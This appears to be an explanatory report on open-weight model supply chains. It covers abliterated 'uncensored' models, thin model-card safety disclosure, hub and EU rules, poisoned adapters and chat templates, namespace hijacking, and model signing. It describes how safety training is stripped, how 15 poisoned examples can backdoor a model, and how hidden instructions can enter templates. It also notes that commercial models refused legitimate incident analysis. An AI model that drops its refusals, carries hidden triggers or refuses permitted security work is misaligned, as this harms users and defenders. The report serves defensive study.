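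The size of the modified models made no clear difference to how often they complied, and one with 14 billion weights complied more often than several much larger ones. The type of request mattered more. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as how to write a phishing message, rose from almost zero to over 75%, while compliance with requests for biased content rose least.

The label "uncensored" was therefore broadly accurate for these 20 models, although on average they refused or failed to answer a fifth of the requests. Sokhansanj chose them to cover the main model families and favoured large, recent versions, so a small or badly made model could behave differently.

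### How many cards mention safety?

Few model cards have a note about safety that users could check to avoid weakened models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected the cards of 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters for four small base models, using data from January 2026. They kept the 1,298 cards that contained at least one term related to fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora" or "refusal". They then used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to check whether each card documented the model's task, training method, training data, and any safety-related intent or measure.

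Only 147 cards passed the safety question, or 5.5% of the original 2,688. The researchers repeated the process for two larger base models.

| Base models | Fine-tunes and adapters | Cards left after the word search | Cards documenting the training data | Cards documenting any safety intent or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 1 to 2 billion weights | 2,688 | 1,298 | 362 | 147 (5.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 815 | 324 (9.7%) |
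| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 57 | 12 (9.1%) |

These percentages are rough. Han and Takahashi used the process to choose well-documented models for testing, not to measure disclosure. The word search may have missed some relevant cards, and a judge as small as Llama-3.1-8B probably misclassified others. But even if the true figure is twice the reported 5.5%, about nine in ten cards contain no safety note.

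A safety note doesn't necessarily mean the model is safe. Han and Takahashi counted a card as documenting safety if it openly stated that the uploader had removed the model's refusals, so the 147 cards cover both models with added protections and models with none.

A missing safety note does not prove that anyone removed safety training. Han and Takahashi also recorded no safety note for Alibaba's official release of Qwen3-1.7B. Most uploaders of small fine-tunes write very little about them, and only 13% of the cards documented even the training data.

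### What happens to safety in ordinary fine-tuning?

Han and Takahashi also tested some of these models. They averaged each model's safety scores over five sets of harmful requests and compared the result with the official chat model's score. The table shows six modified versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

| What the model was made for | Safety note on the card | Change in safety score, in points |
|---|---|---|
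| General chat, trained on a content-safety dataset | Content safety | −14.2 |
| Programming | None | −3.1 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Human oversight | −2.0 |
| Answering without refusals (abliterated) | Refusals removed | −1.9 |
| Calling software functions | Documented safety | −1.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | None | +6.2 |

The safety notes on the model cards were poor predictors of the results. The card for the model whose safety fell most mentioned content safety, while the model that became safer had no safety note.

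Fine-tuning may not have caused the 14-point fall. In the layer the researchers compared, this model's weights differed from the official chat model's as much as the weights of Meta's base model did, and the base model hasn't been trained to refuse. The maker probably started from the base model, so there was little safety training to lose. The programming model's weights differed by the same amount, but it lost only 3.1 points, so the starting point can't fully explain the fall.

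The abliterated model's small fall is surprising given Sokhansanj's results. One likely reason is that Han and Takahashi gave every model a system message telling it to refuse unsafe requests. Users who omit such a message might see much larger differences. The scores are also uncertain because three language models judged the answers, and in a later check all three agreed only 22% of the time.

Han and Takahashi report that safety fell by an average of 4.9 points across the Llama models, but this includes the raw base model and the abliterated one. The five other fine-tunes that showed neither signs of deliberate removal nor a 14-point fall lost only 1.1 points on average. The four Qwen fine-tunes did not become less safe on average. Fine-tuning therefore sometimes weakens safety by accident, but in this small sample the effect was usually mild and hard to predict.

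The study also includes two models whose makers must have known that they were training on harmful replies. Neither model's card had a safety note. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.5 points below the official model on an average of scores for safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability. Both models had "harmful" in their names, which gave attentive users some warning, but a maker who wanted to hide the training could have chosen another name.

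### How the models spread into applications

People who use an application may never see its model's label on the hub, because a developer chose the model for them. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, use one by default or recommend one.

GPT-5 classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group (37%), while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

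Someone looking for an uncensored chatbot presumably knows what they are getting. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored open models, all from a search for services that advertised this. People using a document tool have less reason to ask about its model. Another 110 of the GitHub applications mention Telegram, where users talk to a bot and may never see the model's name.

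Even a visible name may not reveal that a model lacks refusals. Models from the Dolphin family power 30% of the applications, and nothing in that name suggests missing refusals. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's popularity mainly to Ollama, whose public library lets developers add it with one command. Of the applications' description pages, 43% mentioned Ollama and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

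10a Labs counted applications, not users, so its figures can't show how many people use an uncensored model without knowing it. Most of the applications are probably small, since together they had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs links this to Ollama's growth because the rise began before Heretic appeared. That is plausible, but developers were also building more AI applications of every kind, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with ordinary models.

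### A proposed safety card

Popular models have better documentation than most fine-tunes. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety information for 75.2%. That figure is probably too high, because the safety terms they searched for included "capabilities", "availability" and "environment", which can appear on a card with no safety information. Only 21.2% of the models had a policy on what people may use them for.

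Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card with a fixed set of questions. An uploader would fill in:

- the exact base model, and any merging or training on another model's output
- the kinds of safety training the model received
- how it responded to harmful requests, including rephrased ones and jailbreaks
- known failures, and anything the uploader did not test

The card would also carry a notice that the safety results apply only to this release, and that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. People who modify the model could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word.

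A box for test results on harmful requests would help most when developers weaken safety training by accident. Having to fill it in may lead them to run a test they would otherwise have skipped, and if they left it empty, users would at least know that nobody had tested the model.

The template would do little against an uploader who hides a change, since the uploader supplies the answers. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by the hub. They also respond to the objection that long forms put off developers and often go unread, arguing that people who build on models are more expert than ordinary consumers. But their template runs to several pages, and many uploaders of small fine-tunes don't currently name their training data. A hub would probably get more answers by requiring only two or three questions, such as whether the uploader tested refusals and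 what the results were.

Licences do little to prevent the removal of safety training. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the sample, grants broad rights to change and redistribute a model, and Chae and colleagues argue that it does not allow for limits on use. Removing the refusals from a model released under this licence is therefore unlikely to breach it.

### What does Hugging Face forbid?

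Hugging Face's content policy restricts content with harmful purposes, but removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily breach it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also covers content meant to generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, a clause lets Hugging Face act against other models case by case but sets out no criteria for doing so.

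In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that similar models were still available in November. The same uploader offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 that required users to accept conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Another uploader described their version of GLM-5.3 as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one of these models.

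These advertisements describe a real capability. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

A rule that depends on a model's stated purpose is easy to evade. An uploader can delete "offensive cyber" from the name and publish the same weights, which leaves users with less information. If Hugging Face mainly removes models with frank labels, uploaders have a reason to write vaguer ones. It could avoid this by testing what the models do, or by requiring uploaders to label models whose refusals have been removed and acting against those who don't.

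Hugging Face's existing labels depend largely on the uploader's cooperation. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag that uploaders can add to their cards to mark violent and sexual content, and a button that lets users report a model.

Uncensored models also tend to have many copies, which stay online when the original is removed. 10a Labs found that other accounts had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 original models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the image-model hub Civitai banned models of real people, its users organised to save them and re-uploaded thousands to Hugging Face.

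10a Labs concludes that removing original models does little to reduce the supply. Its data suggest that a hub could have more effect by targeting the three accounts that made over half of the compressed copies. But other accounts might take over their work, and the study can't show how quickly.

### When does a modifier have legal duties in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting its training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

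Removing refusals comes nowhere near this limit. The Commission generally treats a model that generates text or images as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²². By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

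That is roughly 70,000 times below the limit, even for the smallest model that would normally count.

The computing limit is only a guide. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). Removing a very powerful model's refusals could arguably meet this test with very little computing. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

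The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models probably don't currently require most people who upload an uncensored model to label it. Even someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model would normally have to document only the changes and any new training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2026.

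Other parts of the Act may apply to whoever builds a product with the model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the think tank CERRE explains that a person whose changes make an AI system high-risk can become its provider. High-risk uses include some in medicine and hiring, but Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

A new ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that it also reaches providers of general-purpose AI that lack reasonable safeguards. Whether the ban applies to someone who strips those safeguards from an image model may again depend on whether that person counts as a provider.

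California's law on frontier AI is even narrower. Chae and colleagues note that its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they exclude almost everyone who modifies models as a hobby.

### Is removing refusals legitimate?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a hub full of such models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a large difference between that and offering the result to everyone. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some abliterated models also encourage users who describe violent plans, which could be dangerous for an isolated person.

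Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, regards safety training as censorship by a few large companies. Weidmann sees an AI model as a tool, like a search engine, that remains legitimate even when criminals use it. Weidmann also fears that the powerful will keep their power permanently if only they have unrestricted models, and is working to keep Heretic available even if hubs remove the models made with it.

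Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, commercial models refused to help analyse the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The company used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 instead. This is a good argument for models with fewer needless refusals, but a weaker one for removing refusals altogether, since SiliconANGLE doesn't describe GLM 5.2 as uncensored.

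The two sides disagree about whether sharing ready-made copies of models without safety training adds to the danger. Heretic has made removing the training so easy that banning these copies from hubs would hardly delay a determined person. But Dolphin's popularity suggests that many developers use whatever they can install with one command, which supports Woodward's view that distribution matters.

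How much harm results is much less clear. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. These are anecdotes, and better evidence is hard to collect because the models run on people's own computers, where neither the developer nor the hub can see the prompts. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn."

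## How far do software supply-chain frameworks fit shared models?

Software companies have standard ways to record how they built a program and what it contains, and the same kinds of records would suit adapters fairly well. They would help users see where a file came from and notice if someone had swapped it. But hubs collect only part of this information, and even a complete record can't show what a model's weights will make it do.

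Suppose a company publishes a base model, and someone else publishes a dataset of medical questions and answers. A third person uses the dataset to train an adapter for the base model. A fourth merges the adapter into the model, and a fifth compresses the result into a GGUF file that runs on a laptop. Anyone who downloads the GGUF file depends on all five publishers, but may know only the name of the last account.

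### Recording how someone made a file

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software on its way to the user. It divides its requirements into levels, each with stronger guarantees than the one below. Its main tool is a build record, which identifies a finished program by its hash and lists the inputs, settings and system that produced it.

For the medical adapter, the training run takes the place of the build. A full record would contain the hash of `adapter_model.safetensors`, the exact versions of the base model, dataset and training script, settings such as the rank, and the name of the service that ran the training.

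At level 1 the record only has to exist, so the adapter's maker could write anything in it. At level 2 a hosted service creates and signs the record, and at level 3 the service also prevents the person who started the build from tampering with it. Someone who trains an adapter on a home computer can't get past level 1, which probably rules out the higher levels for many hobbyists.

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, announced in November 2025, adds a Source Track, a set of requirements for how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). An adapter's dataset is the closest thing it has to source code, but a dataset is much harder to review than code. In Lelle's experiments, 15 poisoned examples were enough to give a 7-billion-weight model a reliable backdoor, and a reviewer could easily miss 15 examples among thousands. A working draft described in SLSA's *What's new* would add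 a track for dependencies, the components a maker takes from other people. For an adapter, these include the base model and usually the dataset.

### Listing what a file contains

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search its bills to see which products contain that library. If the medical dataset turned out to contain poisoned examples, an investigator could use complete bills to trace it to the adapter, the merged model and the GGUF file.

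The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both cover AI models. Ecma International adopted version 1.7 of CycloneDX as *Standard ECMA-424* in December 2025. In CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, an example record for a fictional text-to-speech model lists version 0.9.0 of another model as its ancestor, with links to the ancestor's model card and to an account of how its developers made it. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has had separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0 in 2024.

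The ancestor entry is part of CycloneDX's pedigree. HexDocs' *API Reference* explains that the pedigree is for components that people modify, redistribute or combine, as they do with models on a hub. The format therefore already has a place for most of what a user would want to know about a merged model. But a bill of materials contains only what its author enters, and one missing entry can hide everything earlier in the chain.

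### What a hub records at each step

Hugging Face keeps a history of every repository, so anyone can see which account changed a file and when. Uploaders choose whether to provide most other information.

| File | What a complete record would hold | What Hugging Face has today | What often goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | File hashes, training data, code and settings | File hashes and history, plus whatever the developer describes | The exact training data |
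| Dataset | The source of each example and all later edits | File history and an optional description | Where the examples came from |
| Adapter | Exact versions of the base model, dataset and training script, and all settings | Usually the base model's name, the rank and α, and sometimes the dataset's name | The base model's exact version and the training script |
| Merged model | Exact versions of both inputs, the merging program and its settings | An optional tag naming the base model | The adapter's name, and any sign that there was one |
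| Compressed copy | Exact version of the merged model, the compression program and its settings, and the source of the chat template | An optional tag naming the source model | The source's exact version, and who wrote the template |

Documentation gaps accumulate as people build on each other's models. Han and Takahashi found that few model cards for small fine-tunes and adapters document the training data. If an adapter's maker leaves out the dataset, the people who later merge and compress the model can't record it either.

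Merging and compressing are the easiest steps to check, because they are short calculations that someone else can repeat. If W is a matrix in the base model and W' the same matrix in the merged model, then

W' − W = (α/r)BA

apart from rounding. With the exact base model and adapter, anyone can calculate both sides. A large difference would mean that the uploader had changed something else as well, such as adding a second adapter. Rounding makes small changes harder to detect, particularly in 16-bit files.

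A tester could also repeat the compression with the same program and settings, then compare the two GGUF files. This would expose an altered chat template or malware attached to the end of the file, as in the Mir2k models. But both checks need the exact inputs, and hubs don't require uploaders to name them.

### Lists of known attacks

Threat catalogues list known attacks so that security teams can check their defences against them. They don't contain records of individual files. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers most of the dangers described so far. In release 2026.07, the entry on unsafe AI files includes saved models, configuration files, tokenizer data and chat templates. It also explains that such a file can do harm through a program's normal features, without exploiting a flaw.

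ATLAS also rates how far each attack has progressed. It rates hiding malware in model files as "Realized", which means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Altering a model's weights to change its behaviour is only "Demonstrated", which means that it has worked in a realistic test.

Altering a chat template is also rated "Demonstrated", but that entry dates from 31 July 2026. Four months later, Düzgün found templates on Hugging Face that attackers had poisoned, so the rating in this release is out of date.

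OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications that use language models. The entry *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* names malicious LoRA adapters as a danger, including in projects where people merge models. It also warns that model cards do not guarantee a model's origin.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on 3 August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the supply-chain entry covers adapters and model files as well as ordinary software. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that this entry fell from third place to fourth, mainly because the risk of giving AI systems too much autonomy rose from sixth to third.

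The ranking is weak evidence about how common these attacks are. A vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the result, and an analysis of 7,714 incidents for the rest. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which mostly record flaws in software, so an adapter that quietly gave bad medical advice would probably not appear there.

### Look-alike names and abandoned accounts

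Attackers have long published malicious software packages under names that resemble popular ones, hoping people will mistype or misread them. This is easier on a model hub. On PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, each package name is unique, so an impostor has to change the spelling. On Hugging Face, only the account name has to be unique, and any account can publish a model called `privacy-filter`. The fake Privacy Filter used OpenAI's exact model name under the account `Open-OSS`, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* describes it as a look-alike attack.

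Even a download from the correct account name may be unsafe if the original owner has deleted the account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows that another person can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the old model's name. Programs that load the model by name will then download the replacement.

Users may get no warning when an attacker takes over an account name. If the old owner simply deleted the account, programs that use its model stop working until someone registers the name again. But if the owner first transferred the model to another account, for example after a company merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the old account later disappears and an attacker registers its name, the redirect ends and users receive the attacker's model with no interruption.

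Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services let customers run models from Hugging Face and still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each test, the researchers registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names that could be registered.

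These were demonstrations, and Saraf and Balassiano don't report any attacker using the method. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. That protects Vertex AI customers, but not people whose own programs contain an abandoned name.

### Pinning, private copies and isolation

Software developers guard against unexpected changes by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a package. Hugging Face users can do the same by specifying a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of a repository. If an attacker takes over an abandoned name, the new repository won't contain the requested commit, and loading should fail instead of fetching the attacker's file.

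Pinning also protects against changes made after a review. The Mir2k models had harmless chat templates until 26 November 2026, so someone who had reviewed and pinned an earlier version would have kept the harmless template.

A model's name identifies its version less reliably than a pinned version does. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 models and found that only 0.66% of changes appeared as a version number in the model's name. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classes a missing version as a fault in a program, because a model's behavior can change without notice while its name stays the same.

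In the medical example, a user has to pin the adapter and the base model separately, because the adapter's configuration often doesn't specify the base model's version. Pinning also blocks later corrections and gives no protection if the pinned version was already malicious.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations with sensitive systems scan and check models, then keep their own copies. Their programs then load models only from this private mirror, so changes on the hub can't affect them. The mirror requires extra storage, and the organisation has to review every update.

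Loading a model in isolation limits the harm if a review misses malware. A separate machine is safer than a container, because a later version of the fake Qwen2 malware could break out of containers.

### How flagged models spread into other projects

The best figures on how unsafe models spread come from the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which followed the 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names, searched Spaces, and used base-model tags to find derivatives.

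| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | How far they had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 111 repositories, with 185 packages |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

These figures measure possible exposure. The model with the most mentions, 976, is one Hugging Face made for testing software. A mention doesn't prove that anyone loads the model, and many of the flags are probably false alarms. But the search also missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, and derivatives whose uploaders left out the base-model tag.

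Of the 419 derivatives, 43 (10%) were also flagged, compared with about 3.7% of all models Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. The derivatives may have inherited the problem, or their makers may have used the same library and file format. Only four of the 24 derivatives of the popular sentiment classifier in the study had moved to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues also studied how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories use flagged models. They converted each file into a graph of how the model's name passes through the program, then used an algorithm to look for the most common structures. In these structures, the name either went straight to a loading function or first passed through a variable, a helper function or a condition. None of them included a check of the model's hash or source.

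This suggests that such checks are rare, but the method could easily have missed them because the algorithm kept only the 50 most common structures for each library. The researchers also removed most text values from the graphs, probably including the commit hashes that developers use to pin a version. The study therefore can't show how many developers pin their models.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how the programs loaded 289 of the flagged models and found 533 places where the code could open a dangerous pickle file. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard that the developer could turn on, and in the other 261, the developer had left out or turned off an available one. The figure of 261 is probably too high, because it includes calls to `torch.load` that didn't set `weights_only`, and recent versions of PyTorch restrict those calls by default.

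Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software packages. Developers who use npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, can keep a lock file with each package's hash and run a command that warns them about known flaws. They found no comparable warning when a program loads a flagged model. Such a warning would be fairly easy to add, because many libraries fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions.

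### Where the comparison with software breaks down

If a program's source code is public, experts can check it for malicious code, then build the program themselves and compare the result with the published file. If the two match exactly, the review of the source also applies to the file. Developers have made this comparison possible for many programs by making their builds repeatable.

For an adapter, a reviewer can read the training script and at least sample the dataset. But repeating the training rarely produces exactly the same weights. One reason is that training often starts from random numbers. Another is that computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

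(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units and may combine their results in a different order each time, which can slightly change the rounded total. These tiny differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Developers can avoid most of them by using the same random numbers and the same order of calculations in every run, but this slows training, and anyone repeating it usually needs the same hardware and software.

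A mismatch between a published adapter and a retrained one is therefore weak evidence of tampering, especially since Lelle found that clean adapters can differ widely from each other. A build record from a trusted service still makes it harder to lie about the dataset, but it can't show whether the dataset contained a backdoor.

Corrections also spread differently. When developers fix a flaw in a software library, anyone whose program uses the library can install the new version. Users can replace an adapter in much the same way if it is kept in a separate file. But once someone has merged the medical adapter into a model, correcting the adapter doesn't change the merged model or the GGUF file. The merge and the compression have to be repeated, often by different people, who may no longer maintain their versions.

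Software has a similar problem when developers copy a library's code into their own program, but an investigator can search for the copied text and maintainers can edit the faulty lines. A merged adapter leaves no such text, and its hash doesn't match anything in the new file. Dong and colleagues also found that further training may not remove a backdoor. A record of ancestry is more valuable for models than for ordinary software because it may be the only practical way to find the affected copies.

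### Most documented attacks are ordinary software attacks

These limits have arguably mattered little so far. The fake Privacy Filter relied on a script, the fake Qwen2 models on custom Python code, and most of the older malicious models on pickle. A company that approved accounts before using their files, kept checked copies, refused custom code and loaded new models in isolation would have avoided most of the harm without needing to understand the weights.

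The ratings in ATLAS fit this argument, as does the further check by Nguyen and colleagues, which flagged none of the 289 models as backdoored. But a backdoored adapter is harder to notice than malware, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

Even so, it makes sense to start with the ordinary precautions, because they address attacks that are already happening and most of the tools exist. They will help companies more than hobbyists, who seldom have a private mirror or a spare machine. They also work best for models from well-known publishers, and uncensored models seldom come from one. Even a fully accurate build record for the Mir2k files might not have shown users that the uploader meant harm.

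## What does a signature on a model prove?

A valid signature proves that whoever controls a particular key or account approved a particular set of files, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the files are safe. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes on its own hub, but signatures are rare on open hubs such as Hugging Face, and users who want to check one usually have to do it by hand.

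### From files to a signature

A digital signature depends on two matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes signatures with it, and anyone who has the public key can check them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the process for models. For an adapter it would go like this:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file in the adapter's folder. Changing a single weight produces a different hash.
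2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result in a separate file, such as `model.sig`.
4. The user's software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the publisher the user expects.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

If f₁ to fₙ are the files and H is the hash function, then

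M = {(name₁, H(f₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fₙ))}

s = Sign(private key, M)

where M is the manifest and s the signature. The user should accept the adapter only if s is a valid signature on M, the signer is the right one, and every hash matches.

Red Hat tested signature verification on a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model. Verification succeeded at first, then failed after `config.json` was deleted, although the weights were unchanged.

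The manifest has to include the small files. If a publisher signs only an adapter's weights, an attacker can still double `lora_alpha` in the configuration or add a hidden instruction to the chat template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses unsigned templates and configuration files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature before use would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release.

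Signing takes little time for most models. In the 2025 position paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 GB repository of Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. The largest model they tried was 2.3 terabytes and took 32 minutes. A 160 MiB adapter should take about a second even on a much slower machine, with most of that time spent contacting the signing service.

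### Replacing the long-lived key

A publisher who uses one private key for years has to store it safely, replace it if it leaks, and tell users which public key to trust. Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and public services for signing software, removes most of this work by giving the publisher a new key for each signature.

1. The publisher logs in to an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that proves control of the account.
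2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate service checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account. The certificate is typically valid for only ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, Rekor.
5. Rekor returns proof that it has recorded the entry. The publisher puts this proof beside the model and no longer needs the private key.

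Users can still verify the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the publisher made it while the certificate was valid. They now need to know the publisher's account instead of finding the right public key.

The Rekor log is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare it to the public logs of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of the certificate issuer DigiNotar. Those logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, though they don't prevent one from being issued. Similarly, a company can watch Rekor for models signed in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model as if the company had approved it.

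Someone with access to the publisher's account could sign two versions of a model and send one of them to a chosen victim. Both would appear in the log, but somebody would have to notice the extra entry. Google's (2025) claim that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model is therefore slightly too strong.

### How the proposals developed

Google (2023) proposed using Sigstore and SLSA build records for models. It wanted machine-learning libraries to sign models on saving and verify them on loading, and hubs to mark signed models with a badge.

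The first stable version of a tool for signing models came out in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which signs models of any size or format, with Sigstore or with ordinary keys. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In June the same partners published the file format as a specification so that other tools could read the signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together.

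The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved a broader plan, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), in September. It treats a signature as a way to attach a name to a claim. The claim may be that a model has a certain hash, that someone made it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. The user decides whose claims to believe before checking any signature, and stops trusting a publisher who turns out to have lied.

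CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally right after training, and verifying the signature just before the model loads. Each fine-tuned or compressed version needs a new signature. CoSAI describes three stages of adoption: signing the files, linking each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and adding signed details that a company's software can check automatically. The published tool mainly supports the first stage.

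### The position paper's case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers are already exploiting the open-model supply chain and that hubs should adopt signing now. They point to malware on hubs, accounts that imitate well-known companies, and 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that researchers had found by 2023. An attacker could use a leaked token to upload a malicious model under someone else's name.

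The paper considers the objections that these aren't the most urgent problems with open models, that the tools are changing too fast, and that any real solution would cost too much. It answers the cost objection fairly well with its measurements. To deal with changing tools, it suggests adding signing to hubs first, so that signing doesn't depend on any one machine-learning library. Its case that signing is more urgent than other measures is weaker. Most of the attacks found on hubs since then came from the attackers' own accounts, where a valid signature would have been easy to get.

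The paper also proposes a way to make claims about training data without publishing the data. The publisher hashes each item, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Publishing that hash commits the publisher to the whole collection. To prove later that the collection includes a certain item, the publisher reveals only the hashes along one path through this tree, about log₂ n of them for n items, or around 27 for 100 million items. The paper's version can also prove that an item is absent, and it hides the other items.

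Committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second. The maker of a medical adapter could use such a proof to show that a known poisoned example was not in the committed dataset. But the proof applies only to that exact text, so the dataset could still contain a slightly reworded copy.

More seriously, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, the publisher could commit to one dataset and train on another. Preventing this would require a trusted inspector, special hardware that records the training, or a mathematical proof of the whole training run. No one had made such proofs practical for large models when the paper appeared.

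### Who signs, and who checks?

| Hub or publisher | What carries a signature | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC Catalog | All models that NVIDIA publishes there, since March 2025 | Users, by hand |
| IBM | Granite models, as an experimental feature | Users, by hand |
| Kaggle, Google's hub | Models uploaded through a 2025 prototype | The hub, and users if they wish |
| Hugging Face | Changes to a repository, if the uploader chooses | The hub's website, and users with some difficulty |

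NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on the page for Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it proves that NVIDIA published this copy, not that Meta did. They download the certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both without the user noticing, unless the user had kept an earlier copy of the certificate.

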